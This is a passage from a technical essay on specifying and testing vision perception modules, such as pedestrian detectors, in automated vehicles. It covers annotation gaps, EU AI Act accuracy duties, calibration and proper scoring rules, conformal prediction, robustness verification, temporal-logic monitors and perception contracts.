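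Most of the boxes missing from COCO don't affect POPE, though. If annotators labelled 5 of the 30 carrots in a bowl, the recorded answer to whether there is a carrot is still "yes". It would be wrong only if they had missed every carrot. Wrong answers are probably most common for questions about objects that often occur together, because an unlabelled chair is more likely to be in a picture of a table than in a picture of a lake.

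Philosophers treat a hallucination as an experience, but POPE scores answers, which are more like judgements. It also counts errors that are closer to illusions, such as reporting a bench where there is a low wall. POPE counts lucky guesses as correct. For example, a model may report a fork because dinner tables usually have forks, and there may happen to be one. Siegel would compare this to a hallucination that happens to match the scene.

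HallusionBench, another test that *ESC* describes, distinguishes two kinds of error. In "language hallucination", a model relies on what it learned from text, and in "visual illusion", it misreads the image. This distinction is about the source of the error, whereas the philosophers' distinction is about whether the person sees a real object. HallusionBench uses GPT-4o to grade the answers, so its scores depend on that model as well as on human labels.

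### The accuracy figure in EU law

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life. Providers must state the level and its metric in the instructions for use. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

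Article 15 does not apply directly to a detector in a car, because cars fall under the EU's vehicle-approval rules, which only have to take the Act's requirements into account. Article 15 probably would apply directly to a roadside detector that keeps a traffic light red until pedestrians have crossed, because the Act's list includes safety components used in managing road traffic.

Suppose the maker of the roadside detector declares that it finds 93 per cent of pedestrians. Annotators labelled 1,000 pedestrians in the test images, and the detector found 930 of them. They overlooked another 200, most of them small and far away, and the detector found 60 of these. Of all the pedestrians in the images, it therefore found

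(930 + 60) / (1,000 + 200) = 82.5 per cent

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the maker to name the accuracy metric, but doesn't prescribe the reference it is measured against. Article 10 helps somewhat by requiring test data to be as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose, which gives the maker a reason to look for the 200 missing labels. Neither article specifies whether a woman pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, how many annotators should check each image, or how small a person can appear and still count. A buyer who sees only "93 per cent" knows how often the detector agreed with the annotators, but not which people the annotators were told to mark.

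## Outputs that are probabilities

Most detectors attach a number to each box, so the full output is something like "pedestrian, 0.8". If the road is empty, "pedestrian" alone would be false, but "pedestrian, 0.8" may not be. Similarly, a weather forecaster who gives an 80 per cent chance of rain expects one such day in five to stay dry, so a single dry day doesn't show that she was wrong.

In a classifier, the number usually comes from the class scores through a formula called softmax:

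pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Softmax converts scores of 4.1 for "pedestrian", 2.3 for "cyclist" and 1.0 for "background" into 0.826, 0.137 and 0.037. These numbers are positive and add up to 1, as probabilities must, but so are the numbers softmax produces from an untrained network's scores. Whether 0.826 is a good or bad number for this image therefore depends on something other than these two properties.

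An output of 0.8 can't be the chance that a pedestrian is there now, because it would then always be false. Morrison (2016), in *Perceptual Confidence*, explains why with the example of a ball that has rolled away from you. The chance that the ball is 8 metres away is 100 per cent if it is 8 metres away and zero if it isn't, so it is never 50 per cent.

### Experiences that come in degrees

Morrison writes about conscious experience. A man walks towards you from far off. At first he looks as though he could be your friend Isaac, then as though he probably is, and when he is a few metres away you simply see Isaac. According to the view Morrison calls perceptual confidence, your experience, and not just your belief, assigns increasing confidence to his being Isaac.

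He considers how confident you would be if you trusted the experience completely. Suppose you would be 55 per cent confident that the man is Isaac. If the experience had simply represented him as Isaac, you would have been certain. Similarly, when people judge how elongated an oval in the corner of the eye is, they are most confident in one value and less confident in values further from it on either side. If their experience had represented only a range of values, they would have been equally confident in every value within it.

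In *Visual Confidences and Direct Perceptual Justification* (2016), Jessie Munton reaches the same view by considering justification. As fog clears around a tree, you gradually get better grounds for believing that a tree is there. She explains this by saying that a visual state includes both a content and a degree of confidence in that content.

Accuracy conditions are hard to specify for graded states. Suppose a pedestrian is 6 metres away and a distance estimator could give either of two outputs, with numbers adapted from Morrison. Output A assigns 20 per cent to 6 metres, 38 per cent to 7 and 42 per cent to 8. Output B assigns 25 per cent each to 6, 7, 8 and 9 metres. Morrison considers two ways of giving partial credit for near misses.

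| Credit for confidence in 6, 7, 8 and 9 metres | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Output A is more accurate under one rule and output B under the other. Morrison thinks only our interests could favour one rule over the other, so there is often no objective fact about when a graded experience is accurate.

The distinction between veridical and illusory experiences also becomes unclear. On a strict test, any confidence in something false makes an experience illusory, so most experiences of distant people are illusions. A lenient test requires only some confidence in the truth, which makes your experience of Isaac veridical even when he looks more like someone else. Every output of a softmax classifier would fail the strict test and pass the lenient one, because softmax never produces exactly 0 or 1.

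The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this view among those on which some experiences have no accuracy conditions. It cites Madary (2012), Vance, and Raleigh and Vindrola alongside Morrison and Munton, but they don't all agree. Vance argues in *Precision and Perceptual Clarity* (2021) that an experience could assign probabilities through the way it represents things, while its content stays non-probabilistic. If we treated the detector this way, "pedestrian, 0.8" would have the same accuracy condition as "pedestrian, 0.99", and both would be false on an empty road. The 0.137 for "cyclist" is harder to handle, because the output would then have several contents that can't all be true.

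### Leaving the uncertainty to judgement

The main reply to perceptual confidence is that experience doesn't assign probabilities, and that uncertainty arises when someone forms a judgement based on the experience. Morrison (2023), in *Third-personal evidence for perceptual confidence*, illustrates this rival view with a speedometer. The needle may point to exactly 5 miles per hour, but a driver who knows the speedometer is unreliable will doubt the reading.

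In *Precision, not Confidence, Describes the Uncertainty of Perceptual Experience*, Denison (2017) argues that people can assign confidence only once they have categories to choose between, and that the experience itself is only more or less precise. In *Perceptual Confidence and Categorization*, Morrison replies that most of this dispute is about words, but he sees a real disagreement over whether perception sorts things into categories automatically.

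Raleigh and Vindrola (2021), in *Perceptual experience and degrees of belief*, explain the foggy tree without attributing any confidence to the experience. On their account, the experience represents the tree's outline more definitely as the fog clears. They add that an imagined red oval can be just as unclear as one seen in the corner of the eye, although imagining it involves no confidence that an oval is there. Their account works well for blur, but it has more trouble with Morrison's oval, where some values within the range seem more likely than others.

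They also doubt that a probability in the experience could determine how confident someone should be. Suppose you look at a sock, and your experience assigns a probability of 0.9 to its being red. If you know that the lamps are red, you should be less than 90 per cent confident, because a white sock would look red too.

In *How can perceptual experiences explain uncertainty?*, Siegel (2020) takes an intermediate position, that a few experiences may present several incompatible possibilities at once without giving them probabilities. Morrison thinks the scientific evidence supports his view but is not decisive.

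Engineers can build uncertainty into the network or add it afterwards, and either way the controller receives a number that they can test. Temperature scaling adds it afterwards. Engineers divide every class score by a constant T before applying softmax, and choose T using labelled images kept out of training. With T = 2, the 0.826 for "pedestrian" falls to 0.618, though "pedestrian" still comes first. The network itself doesn't change, just as the speedometer doesn't change when the driver learns that it is unreliable.

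### Calibration and the Brier score

A module is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies of what they are about. For every value p that it outputs,

P( pedestrian present | output is p ) = p

If 30 of 100 images show a pedestrian, a module that always outputs 0.3 is calibrated but can't tell the images apart. Another module is also calibrated but far more useful. It outputs 0.9 on 30 images, 27 of which show a pedestrian, and 3/70 (about 0.043) on the other 70, 3 of which show one.

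Real modules output so many different values that few images share the same one. Engineers therefore group similar values into bins and compute the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between a bin's mean output and its observed frequency, weighted by the number of images in each bin. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues warn in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) that the result can depend on the bins. Suppose a module outputs 0.85 on ten images that all show pedestrians and 0.95 on ten images of which eight do. If all twenty images fall in one bin, the mean output and the frequency are both 0.9, so the ECE is zero even though 0.85 is too low and 0.95 is too high.

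The Brier score needs no bins. With yᵢ = 1 if image i shows a pedestrian and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

B = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

and lower is better. The module that always outputs 0.3 scores

(30 × 0.7² + 70 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.21

For the other module, the 30 images with an output of 0.9 contribute 27 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9² = 2.70, and the remaining 70 contribute about 2.87, so its score is about 0.056.

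The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that nobody can improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than the one they hold. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a pedestrian is present with probability q but reports p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on her report, and the squared term is smallest when p = q. If q is 0.3, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she reports 0.3 and 0.30 if she reports 0. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, she would do best by reporting 0, which would exaggerate her confidence that the road is clear.

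For a module, q has to be a frequency, the share of images with a given output that show a pedestrian, because a module has no opinion to report honestly. The squared term then measures miscalibration, and q(1 − q) measures the uncertainty that remains among images with the same output. Both modules above have zero miscalibration, so the whole difference between 0.21 and 0.056 comes from how well they separate images with pedestrians from images without.

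Neither of Morrison's partial-credit rules is proper, because under both of them putting full confidence in a single distance always gives the best expected credit. Requiring a proper rule therefore partly answers his worry that the choice is arbitrary, but more than one rule is proper. The logarithmic score, which penalises an output of p by −ln p when a pedestrian is present, is also proper. Suppose ten images all show pedestrians. One module outputs 0.65 every time, and another outputs 0.99 nine times and 0.01 once. The second has the better Brier score, 0.10 against 0.12, but the worse logarithmic score, 0.47 against 0.43. An engineer who especially fears that a module will give a very low probability when a pedestrian is present has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score, but that reason comes from her purpose, as Morrison would expect.

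### Sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the probabilities with a set of classes. An engineer chooses an error rate α that she will tolerate and sets aside n labelled images. For each image, she computes 1 minus the probability that the module gave to the correct class. She sorts these n values and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold t. For a new image, the module returns every class k for which 1 − pₖ ≤ t. The guarantee is that

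P( correct class is in the set ) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 images and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th value. If that value is 0.88, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.12. The image with probabilities 0.826, 0.137 and 0.037 then gets the set "pedestrian or cyclist".

The guarantee assumes that the 99 images and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally probable. The new image's value is then equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions, so it is among the lowest 90, and therefore within the threshold, with probability at least 0.9. This holds even if the probabilities are uncalibrated or the network is bad, though the sets are usually larger with a bad network.

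Unlike a probability of 0.8, a set of classes is clearly true or false of a single image. "Pedestrian or cyclist" is false if the object is a litter bin. But a module could avoid all errors by always returning every class, just as the simple causal theory avoided them by letting a box mean "pedestrian or poster". The guarantee is also an average over images. If three quarters of the images are taken by day, sets that are right 100 per cent of the time by day and 60 per cent at night are still right 90 per cent of the time overall.

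### Which images count

The Brier score, where lower is better, does give the 0.8 on an empty road a score of 0.8² = 0.64. An output of 1.0 would have scored 1 here, and 0 if a pedestrian had been present. If a pedestrian is present in 80 per cent of such cases, always outputting 0.8 scores 0.16 on average, and always outputting 1.0 scores 0.20. Always outputting 0.8 is therefore the better policy, even though 1.0 scores better on four images out of five, so the score on a single image can't establish which policy is better.

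We can still give the single output an accuracy condition by reading it as the claim that, among images from these streets that get this output, 80 per cent show a pedestrian. If that claim is false, it is false for every image with that output, including those that do show a pedestrian.

Calibration depends on the choice of population, because a module can be calibrated on a set of images but not on its subsets. Suppose that, of the 30 images with an output of 0.9, 15 were taken in clear weather and all contain pedestrians, while 15 were taken in fog and 12 contain pedestrians. The module is calibrated on all 30, but it is underconfident in clear weather and overconfident in fog, where the frequency is only 0.8. Distance can have a larger effect. If the three pedestrians among the other 70 images all appear in the 10 views of distant road, the module outputs 0.043 for those views when the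 frequency is 0.3.

Dividing images into smaller groups doesn't lead to a uniquely correct probability. If every image forms its own group, the frequency is always 0 or 1, and only a module that is always certain and always right is calibrated. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the group the reference class problem. Engineers have to specify the population used to judge a module, including which roads, weather and hours it covers and whether thirty video frames of one pedestrian count as thirty cases or one. Any limit on a module's probability of failure requires the same information. If human labels are the reference, their mistakes also affect the measured calibration.

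A module can lose its calibration when the mix of scenes changes, even if it responds to each kind of scene as before. Suppose the module that outputs 0.9 and 0.043 is used on roads where only 30 images in 1,000 show a pedestrian. It still outputs 0.9 for 27 of the 30 images with pedestrians and for 3 in every 70 of the other images, or about 42 of the 970. Only 27 of these 69 images, or 39 per cent, show a pedestrian.

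### Calibration and coverage under changed conditions

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers for eight tasks and tested them under real changes, such as new locations, different hospital scanners and new ways of staining tissue. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Combining several networks also improved calibration. For single networks, the most effective way to improve calibration under changed conditions was to add a few unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the set used for methods like temperature scaling. But improving calibration under changed conditions often worsened it under the original ones.

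*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for satellite images. One type of output layer was the least overconfident on altered images but had a higher calibration error on clean ones. The alterations were synthetic, and the networks beneath the output layers stayed fixed, so the result may not hold for real changes or fully retrained networks.

A larger change can make the probabilities almost meaningless. According to *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs had calibration errors above 55 per cent on sketches of the same classes. The paper's correction method often brought the error below 15 per cent.

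In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the calibration error of the detector Faster R-CNN rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. Another detector, already badly calibrated in clear weather at 0.44, rose to 0.58 at night. Detectors from the YOLO family kept low calibration errors throughout, although YOLOv8n detected objects noticeably less well at night. A detector can miss more objects without its calibration error rising, because that error normally covers only the boxes the detector returns, and a missed pedestrian has no box and so no probability to check.

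Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, used a conformal method that does count missed objects. Conformal risk control limits the expected share of objects that a detector misses. They kept the detector fixed and chose the highest confidence threshold τ for which

n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R(τ) is the average share of labelled objects missed in the n calibration images. The second term allows for the possibility that the detector misses everything in the new image. With α = 0.2 and 99 images, the measured share can be at most 19.2 per cent.

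This guarantee also assumes exchangeable images, and bad weather breaks that assumption because it persists for minutes or hours and may be rare in the calibration set. A threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night, above the limit of 20 per cent. On another dataset, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1 per cent in fog. Separate thresholds for each condition brought the misses back within the limit, but at night they produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Using separate thresholds in a car also requires identifying the current condition, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably identify fog.

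## Requirements on how outputs behave when the image changes

Checking a module's labels or calibration requires a reference answer for every test image. Engineers don't need one if they compare the module's outputs with each other. If a detector draws a box around a woman in one image, it should still draw one when the image is slightly darker. If an engineer shifts the whole image 10 pixels to the right, the box should move 10 pixels to the right too. Neither requirement contains a definition of "pedestrian", so engineers can state both precisely even though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. This stability is similar to constancy, which Burge treated as a sign of perception, but here engineers use it as a test that a module can pass or fail.

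### The same label for nearby images

Local robustness is the best-known requirement of this kind. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, define it for a network f and a single image x*. For every image x,

if d(x*, x) ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x*)

The distance d is usually the largest change to any one pixel, and ε might be 8 brightness levels out of 255. Any image that breaks the rule is an adversarial example.

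An image has too many neighbours within ε to test one by one, so verification tools check them together. Some translate the network and the requirement into a logical formula and search for a counterexample. If none exists, the requirement holds for every neighbour. Others pass the whole set of neighbours through the network at once, approximating it by a slightly larger shape that contains it. This is faster, but it sometimes fails to prove a requirement that the network meets.

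The definition compares f(x) with f(x*), which may itself be false. A module that outputs "pedestrian" for every image therefore passes at any ε. A detector that labels a poster "pedestrian" also passes if it keeps doing so when the lighting changes a little.

*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) describes a global version of the robustness requirement, in which any two images within ε of each other must get the same label. If "any two images" includes every possible array of pixels, only a module that gives every image the same label can comply. For example, if ε is 8 levels per pixel, an engineer can turn a photograph of a pedestrian into one of an empty road in 32 steps that each stay within ε, so both photographs must get the same label.

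Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness around labelled images that the network classifies correctly. This uses human labels again and extends each one to a small neighbourhood around its image. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) call this approach "data as specification" in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* and show how little it covers. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. One test image of a 1 is 0.53 away from the nearest training image, but the network labels an altered version of that training image only 0.2 away as an 8, so no neighbourhood that a tool could verify around the training image would reach the test image. In a 2021 competition for verification tools, the largest ε was 0.05, and any two MNIST images of the same digit differ by clearly more than that.

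### Changes that people can see through

Frost on a windscreen changes many pixels by far more than 8 levels, but a driver can often still see the car in front. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) therefore lets people determine the range, on the principle that if a change doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the module's either.

They needed one scale for frost, blur and brightness. The settings of the image-editing software wouldn't do, because brightening makes objects harder to see in a bright image and easier to see in a dark one. Their measure of visual change, Δv, compares the altered image with the original:

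Δv = 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image

Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing estimate of image quality that equals 1 when the altered image is as good as the original. To choose realistic changes, Hu and colleagues compared 50 transformations from two software collections against a checklist of hazards for computer vision. They found that 45 could cause a hazard and used eight of these in their experiment.

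Hu and colleagues asked about 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label images as "car" or "not car" after seeing each one for 200 milliseconds. Nobody saw two versions of the same image. For each transformation, the researchers altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and collected five answers for each altered photograph and five for its original, which gave 80,000 answers across all transformations. They then looked for two thresholds in the amount of change. Beyond t_c, people were significantly less accurate than on the originals. Beyond t_p, answers changed significantly more often than after tiny changes.

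| Transformation | t_c | t_p |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For brightness, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead. The two contrast thresholds are far apart, which can happen if about as many wrong answers became right as right answers became wrong. On the small, blurry images of CIFAR-10, both thresholds for frost were 0.61, so engineers can't reuse a threshold for a camera with different image quality.

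The thresholds complete two requirements. Correctness-preservation is

m(altered images with Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m(original images)

where m is the module's accuracy. Prediction-preservation is

s(pairs with Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s(pairs with Δv ≤ ε)

where each pair consists of an original and its altered version, s is the share of pairs in which both get the same label, and ε is now a very small visual change. Only correctness-preservation needs labels. For frost, a module must be as accurate on images with Δv up to 0.84 as it is on clear ones. With Δv up to 0.91, it must keep its labels as often as it does when the frost is barely visible.

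### What 13 classifiers did

None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested satisfied the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. The six ImageNet classifiers came close, losing about half a percentage point of accuracy or less. The seven CIFAR-10 classifiers lost more, and the accuracy of one, RLAT, fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent when the contrast changed.

The test itself is part of the reason that nothing passed. Under Gaussian noise, the classifier ResNet50 lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.61. To be 95 per cent confident, the test adds 1.645 standard deviations and requires the total to be zero or less:

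0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 ≈ 1.45

With the same sampling error, a classifier that lost no accuracy at all would have scored 1.00 and failed too.

The experiment also revealed weaknesses that an existing benchmark, CIFAR-10-C, had missed. On this standard set of distorted images, RLAT had the highest accuracy of the seven classifiers under JPEG compression, at 99.1 per cent. Over the whole range of compression that people tolerate, its accuracy was 94.4 per cent, the fifth highest. The benchmark uses five fixed strengths of each distortion and favours mild ones.

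Hu and colleagues also report that a classifier ranked second for accuracy under JPEG compression came last at keeping its labels unchanged. This result is less secure, because some of the published JPEG figures are inconsistent. RLAT is reported to have changed its label on only 2.3 per cent of images but lost 4.8 points of accuracy, which would require its label to change on at least 4.8 per cent of them.

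### Whether a bad module can pass

An inaccurate module can pass both requirements. A module that always answers "car" never changes its label, so it satisfies prediction-preservation, and it also satisfies correctness-preservation if the original and altered sets contain the same share of cars. Hu and colleagues give an example in which ResNet50 is right about one of three original images and two of six brightened or darkened ones. Its accuracy is 33 per cent on both sets, so it satisfies correctness-preservation, but it fails prediction-preservation because one label changed. A module whose accuracy falls from 99.9 to 99.5 per cent in frost fails correctness-preservation despite its high accuracy. Engineers therefore need to set a minimum accuracy as well, and checking it requires a reference answer.

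These requirements use human vision only to set the range of image changes they cover, not to decide the right answer, so they don't directly copy people's mistakes. If people take a mannequin for a person in any light, a module may still label it a mannequin, as long as the label stays the same when the light changes. But the range can be wrong for the job. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, to make the comparison with machines fair, and a driver who looked for longer could probably cope with thicker frost. The requirements also don't constrain the module's output in fog too thick for people to see through, although the car still has to act in those conditions.

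The human standard makes little sense for radar. People can't look at raw radar returns and see a pedestrian, and VIF estimates how an image looks to people. Fog affects radar much less than human sight, so a limit based on human sight would allow a radar module to fail in conditions where it should work well. An engineer could instead base the limit on what the radar can physically detect.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists ways in which a car's camera can deteriorate, such as scratches, a loose mounting or an ageing sensor. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must find the pedestrians on or near it, in their correct positions, under every condition that results from these faults. A detector that always gives the same output can't meet this requirement, but checking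 it requires knowing where the pedestrians are. Five groups of faults have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 possible combinations, so combining all the groups would give about 80 million conditions. This position paper tests no detector and leaves the choice of the most important conditions to future work.

### Letting a simulator supply the scene

A simulator knows where the pedestrians are because it put them there. Girard-Satabin and colleagues use this fact to write a specification. Let s be a list of scene settings, such as the number of pedestrians, their positions and the weather. The simulator g turns s into an image, and the perception module p has to recover s from the image:

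for every s, ‖ s − p(g(s)) ‖ ≤ ε

Here ε is the error the rest of the car can tolerate, not a change to pixels. Engineers can leave out settings that don't matter, such as the colour of a shop front. They can also prove once that the module meets the requirement, then combine it with different driving rules for different countries.

This requirement can expose stable errors. A lane estimator that always reports a position 10 centimetres too far to the right fails if ε is 5 centimetres. A detector that puts boxes around posters also fails, if the simulator draws posters and its settings distinguish them from people. If the simulator contains no posters, the proof does not cover them. Girard-Satabin and colleagues accept that simulated images must look realistic and cover enough different situations, but nobody can prove that they do.

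Some scenes also defeat every module. If two lists of settings, s₁ and s₂, produce the same image, p gives one answer for both, and that answer can be within ε of both only if

‖ s₁ − s₂ ‖ ≤ 2ε

Suppose a man at 12 metres and a half-size cut-out at 6 metres produce identical images. Their distances differ by 6 metres, so no module can meet a tolerance below 3 metres for both. A counterexample to such a tolerance shows a limit of the camera or the specification, not a fault in the training.

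In 2019, the method was also far from ready for real roads. The paper's example uses small black-and-white images in which each obstacle is one white pixel, and the network must raise an alarm when an obstacle is in the bottom half. This rule is easy to write in terms of pixels, so the example avoids the difficulty the method is meant to solve. The abstract reports a successful proof, but the paper leaves the results to a later version. To apply the method to a driving simulator, engineers would also have to describe the simulator in logic.

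### Using a second network as the definition

Another way to avoid defining a concept in pixels is to train a network to recognise it. Xie and colleagues use a stop sign as their example. If g is a network trained to recognise stop signs and f is the network that controls the car, the requirement is

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

A verification tool can look for an image that violates this. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two networks don't share systematic errors. Regulators could eventually publish such networks as references. appliedAI's *Neuro Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* summarises the experiments, in which Xie and colleagues applied the method to handwritten digits and German traffic signs, and says that it works only for fairly small networks.

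A violation shows that the two networks disagree, but not which one is wrong. If both mistake a poster for a pedestrian, they agree and the tool finds no violation. A car that always decelerates also passes, since the requirement doesn't specify when the car may keep its speed.

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) checked a module developed by Audi that uses camera images to suggest where the car should go next. They connected the concept network to the module's last layers, and it uses the module's internal values to detect whether the road bends sharply to the right. Because the two networks share these values, the verification tool has to analyse only the last few layers.

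One study used data from one stretch of a German motorway to prove that the module never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but could not prove that it never suggests going straight on. The proof assumes that the internal values stay within the range seen in training, so the car needs a monitor that warns when they don't. It excludes any bend that the concept network misses. If 2 per cent of images show a bend that the network doesn't recognise, the guarantee covers at most 98 per cent of images.

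For some concepts, such as traffic in neighbouring lanes, the concept network did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the module had already discarded this information because its output didn't depend on it. Similarly, if a detector's last layers respond identically to a man and a poster, a concept network attached to those layers couldn't tell them apart, although an independent one might.

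### Patterns of activity inside the network

Geng and colleagues look for the definition inside the network. In the networks they study, each neuron is either active or inactive for a given image. For each digit, the activation pattern consists of the neurons that are active for at least 99 per cent of the training images and those that are inactive for at least 99 per cent. They use a verification tool to prove that every possible image that fits the pattern for 1 gets the label 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84 per cent) fit the pattern. For the other digits, between 71 and 82 per cent of test images fit their patterns.

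This is a large improvement on neighbourhoods around training images, which covered no test images. Geng and colleagues also call the pattern a reasonable machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in MNIST. But the proof connects the network's internal state to its output, not to the digit on the paper. If a detector learned from labels that counted mannequins as pedestrians, mannequins would help define its "pedestrian" pattern. A tool might then prove that every input with this pattern gets the label "pedestrian", and the detector would meet its specification while mislabelling mannequins.

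In one example from Geng and colleagues, a test image labeled 7 fits the pattern for 1. They attribute the mismatch to a wrong label, and they may be right, since the image looks ambiguous. But the pattern isn't enough to determine whether the label is wrong, because it came from the network whose answer is in doubt.

A pattern of neuron activations is more useful as a warning. If a detector outputs "pedestrian" while its neurons are in an unusual state, engineers have a reason to inspect the image. They might catch some adversarial examples and patches of glare this way, but not errors that occur while the neurons are in a usual state.

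### Consistency from frame to frame

A camera in a moving car records the same pedestrian many times, so engineers can also check whether the outputs fit together over time. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* gives this example: a new object must get a class within one second and then keep it until it disappears. For an object k and any two frames i and j after it has received a class,

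class(k, i) = class(k, j)

Temporal logics are formal languages that can express requirements such as an object keeping the same class from frame to frame. A program can check this requirement against a recording without labels for what was actually on the road. In one KITTI recording, the detector SqueezeDet labelled someone a cyclist in the first two frames and a pedestrian in the third, 0.08 seconds after the first. That breaks the requirement whichever label is right. If the requirement is too strict, engineers can instead require the correct class in four frames out of five, but checking that requires labels for the correct class.

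Dokhanchi and colleagues developed timed quality temporal logic in 2018 to express requirements on classes and times. Spatio-temporal perception logic adds the ability to describe how regions of the image relate to each other. Engineers can use it to require that objects don't jump across the image between frames, or that every three-dimensional box contains at least one laser-scanner point. The laser requirement could expose a box that glare has triggered over an empty road, but not one triggered by a poster, because the poster also reflects the laser.

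Applying the logic to human labels also revealed inconsistencies in public driving datasets. Checking a complicated requirement can take a lot of computing, but a program can efficiently check recordings against requirements written in a simpler part of the logic.

The software in the Tempe crash would have failed the requirement that an object keep one class, but it would have passed if it had classified the woman as a vehicle throughout. A detector that never reports anyone also passes, since it has no objects whose class could change. So does a tracker that treats someone as a new object whenever her label changes. But an accurate module can fail, because its output should change from "cyclist" to "pedestrian" when a cyclist gets off and starts to push her bicycle.

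### Temporal requirements over embeddings

These logics still need a detector to supply the objects and their classes. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, propose doing without one. Their monitor compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that an encoder produces from images. Similar scenes tend to have similar embeddings. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, such as a robot's gripper with nothing in it, and the monitor counts the situation as present when

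min distance( current embedding, reference embeddings ) ≤ ε

She can then combine such conditions with words like "always" and "until". In one example, ε is 0.409 and the distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The requirement "the gripper is always empty" therefore fails in the fourth frame, when the gripper has picked something up.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated car and on robot arms. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of events that the monitor detects, and has a maximum of 1. For the car, the monitor agreed with the true state more than 96 per cent of the time, but F1 was between 0.80 and 0.85, which can happen when events are rare. On three sets of simulated arm tasks, the monitor's average F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.79 for the better of two existing methods, but its F1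 for sorting blocks was only 0.59. In recordings of real robots, its F1 was 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a small vision-language model. That comparison covered only five episodes, and the monitor got the order of events wrong in one of them.

The method still relies on reference answers, because Kapoor and colleagues chose ε using frames with known true states. Choosing ε with a conformal method raised the share of moments when the simulated car had reached its goal that the monitor detected from 83 to 93 per cent, but the share of its reports that were correct fell from 87 to 79 per cent.

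Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor works badly when the encoder gives similar embeddings to situations that differ in important ways. If an engineer used photographs of pedestrians as references, a poster of a pedestrian might be well within ε of them. The monitor would then wrongly report a pedestrian in every frame that showed the poster, but it would still satisfy a requirement that its report stay the same from frame to frame.

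## Requirements tied to the state of the world and the task

A detector can be consistent and still wrong, for example if it labels a poster "pedestrian" in every frame. If it instead misses a real pedestrian in one frame out of ten, its output is inconsistent, but the car may still stop in time. Whether either error matters depends on what the car does with the output.

Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, therefore recommends specifying the whole system first. Nobody can define a car in pixels, but the purpose of an emergency-braking system fits on one line:

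always: distance(own car, obstacle) > Δ

where Δ is the minimum safe distance. This requirement mentions neither the image nor the network's output. Seshia shows two images that the same network misclassifies while it controls the brakes. One of the errors has no effect on safety, and the other is a real hazard, although a benchmark would count each as one error.

Engineers then have to derive the perception module's requirement from the requirement on the car. They do this by comparing the module's estimate with the true state of the road, not with the image.

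### The two conditions of a perception contract

A perception contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of outputs that the module may give there. Let R be a set of safe states that the car can always stay inside if it chooses the right action. As before, h(x, e) is the module's output in state x under conditions e, g is the controller and f gives the next state. Miao and colleagues define a contract by two conditions:

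1. Conformance: for every x in R and every listed condition e, the output h(x, e) is in M(x).
2. Correctness: for every x in R and every output y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) is in R.

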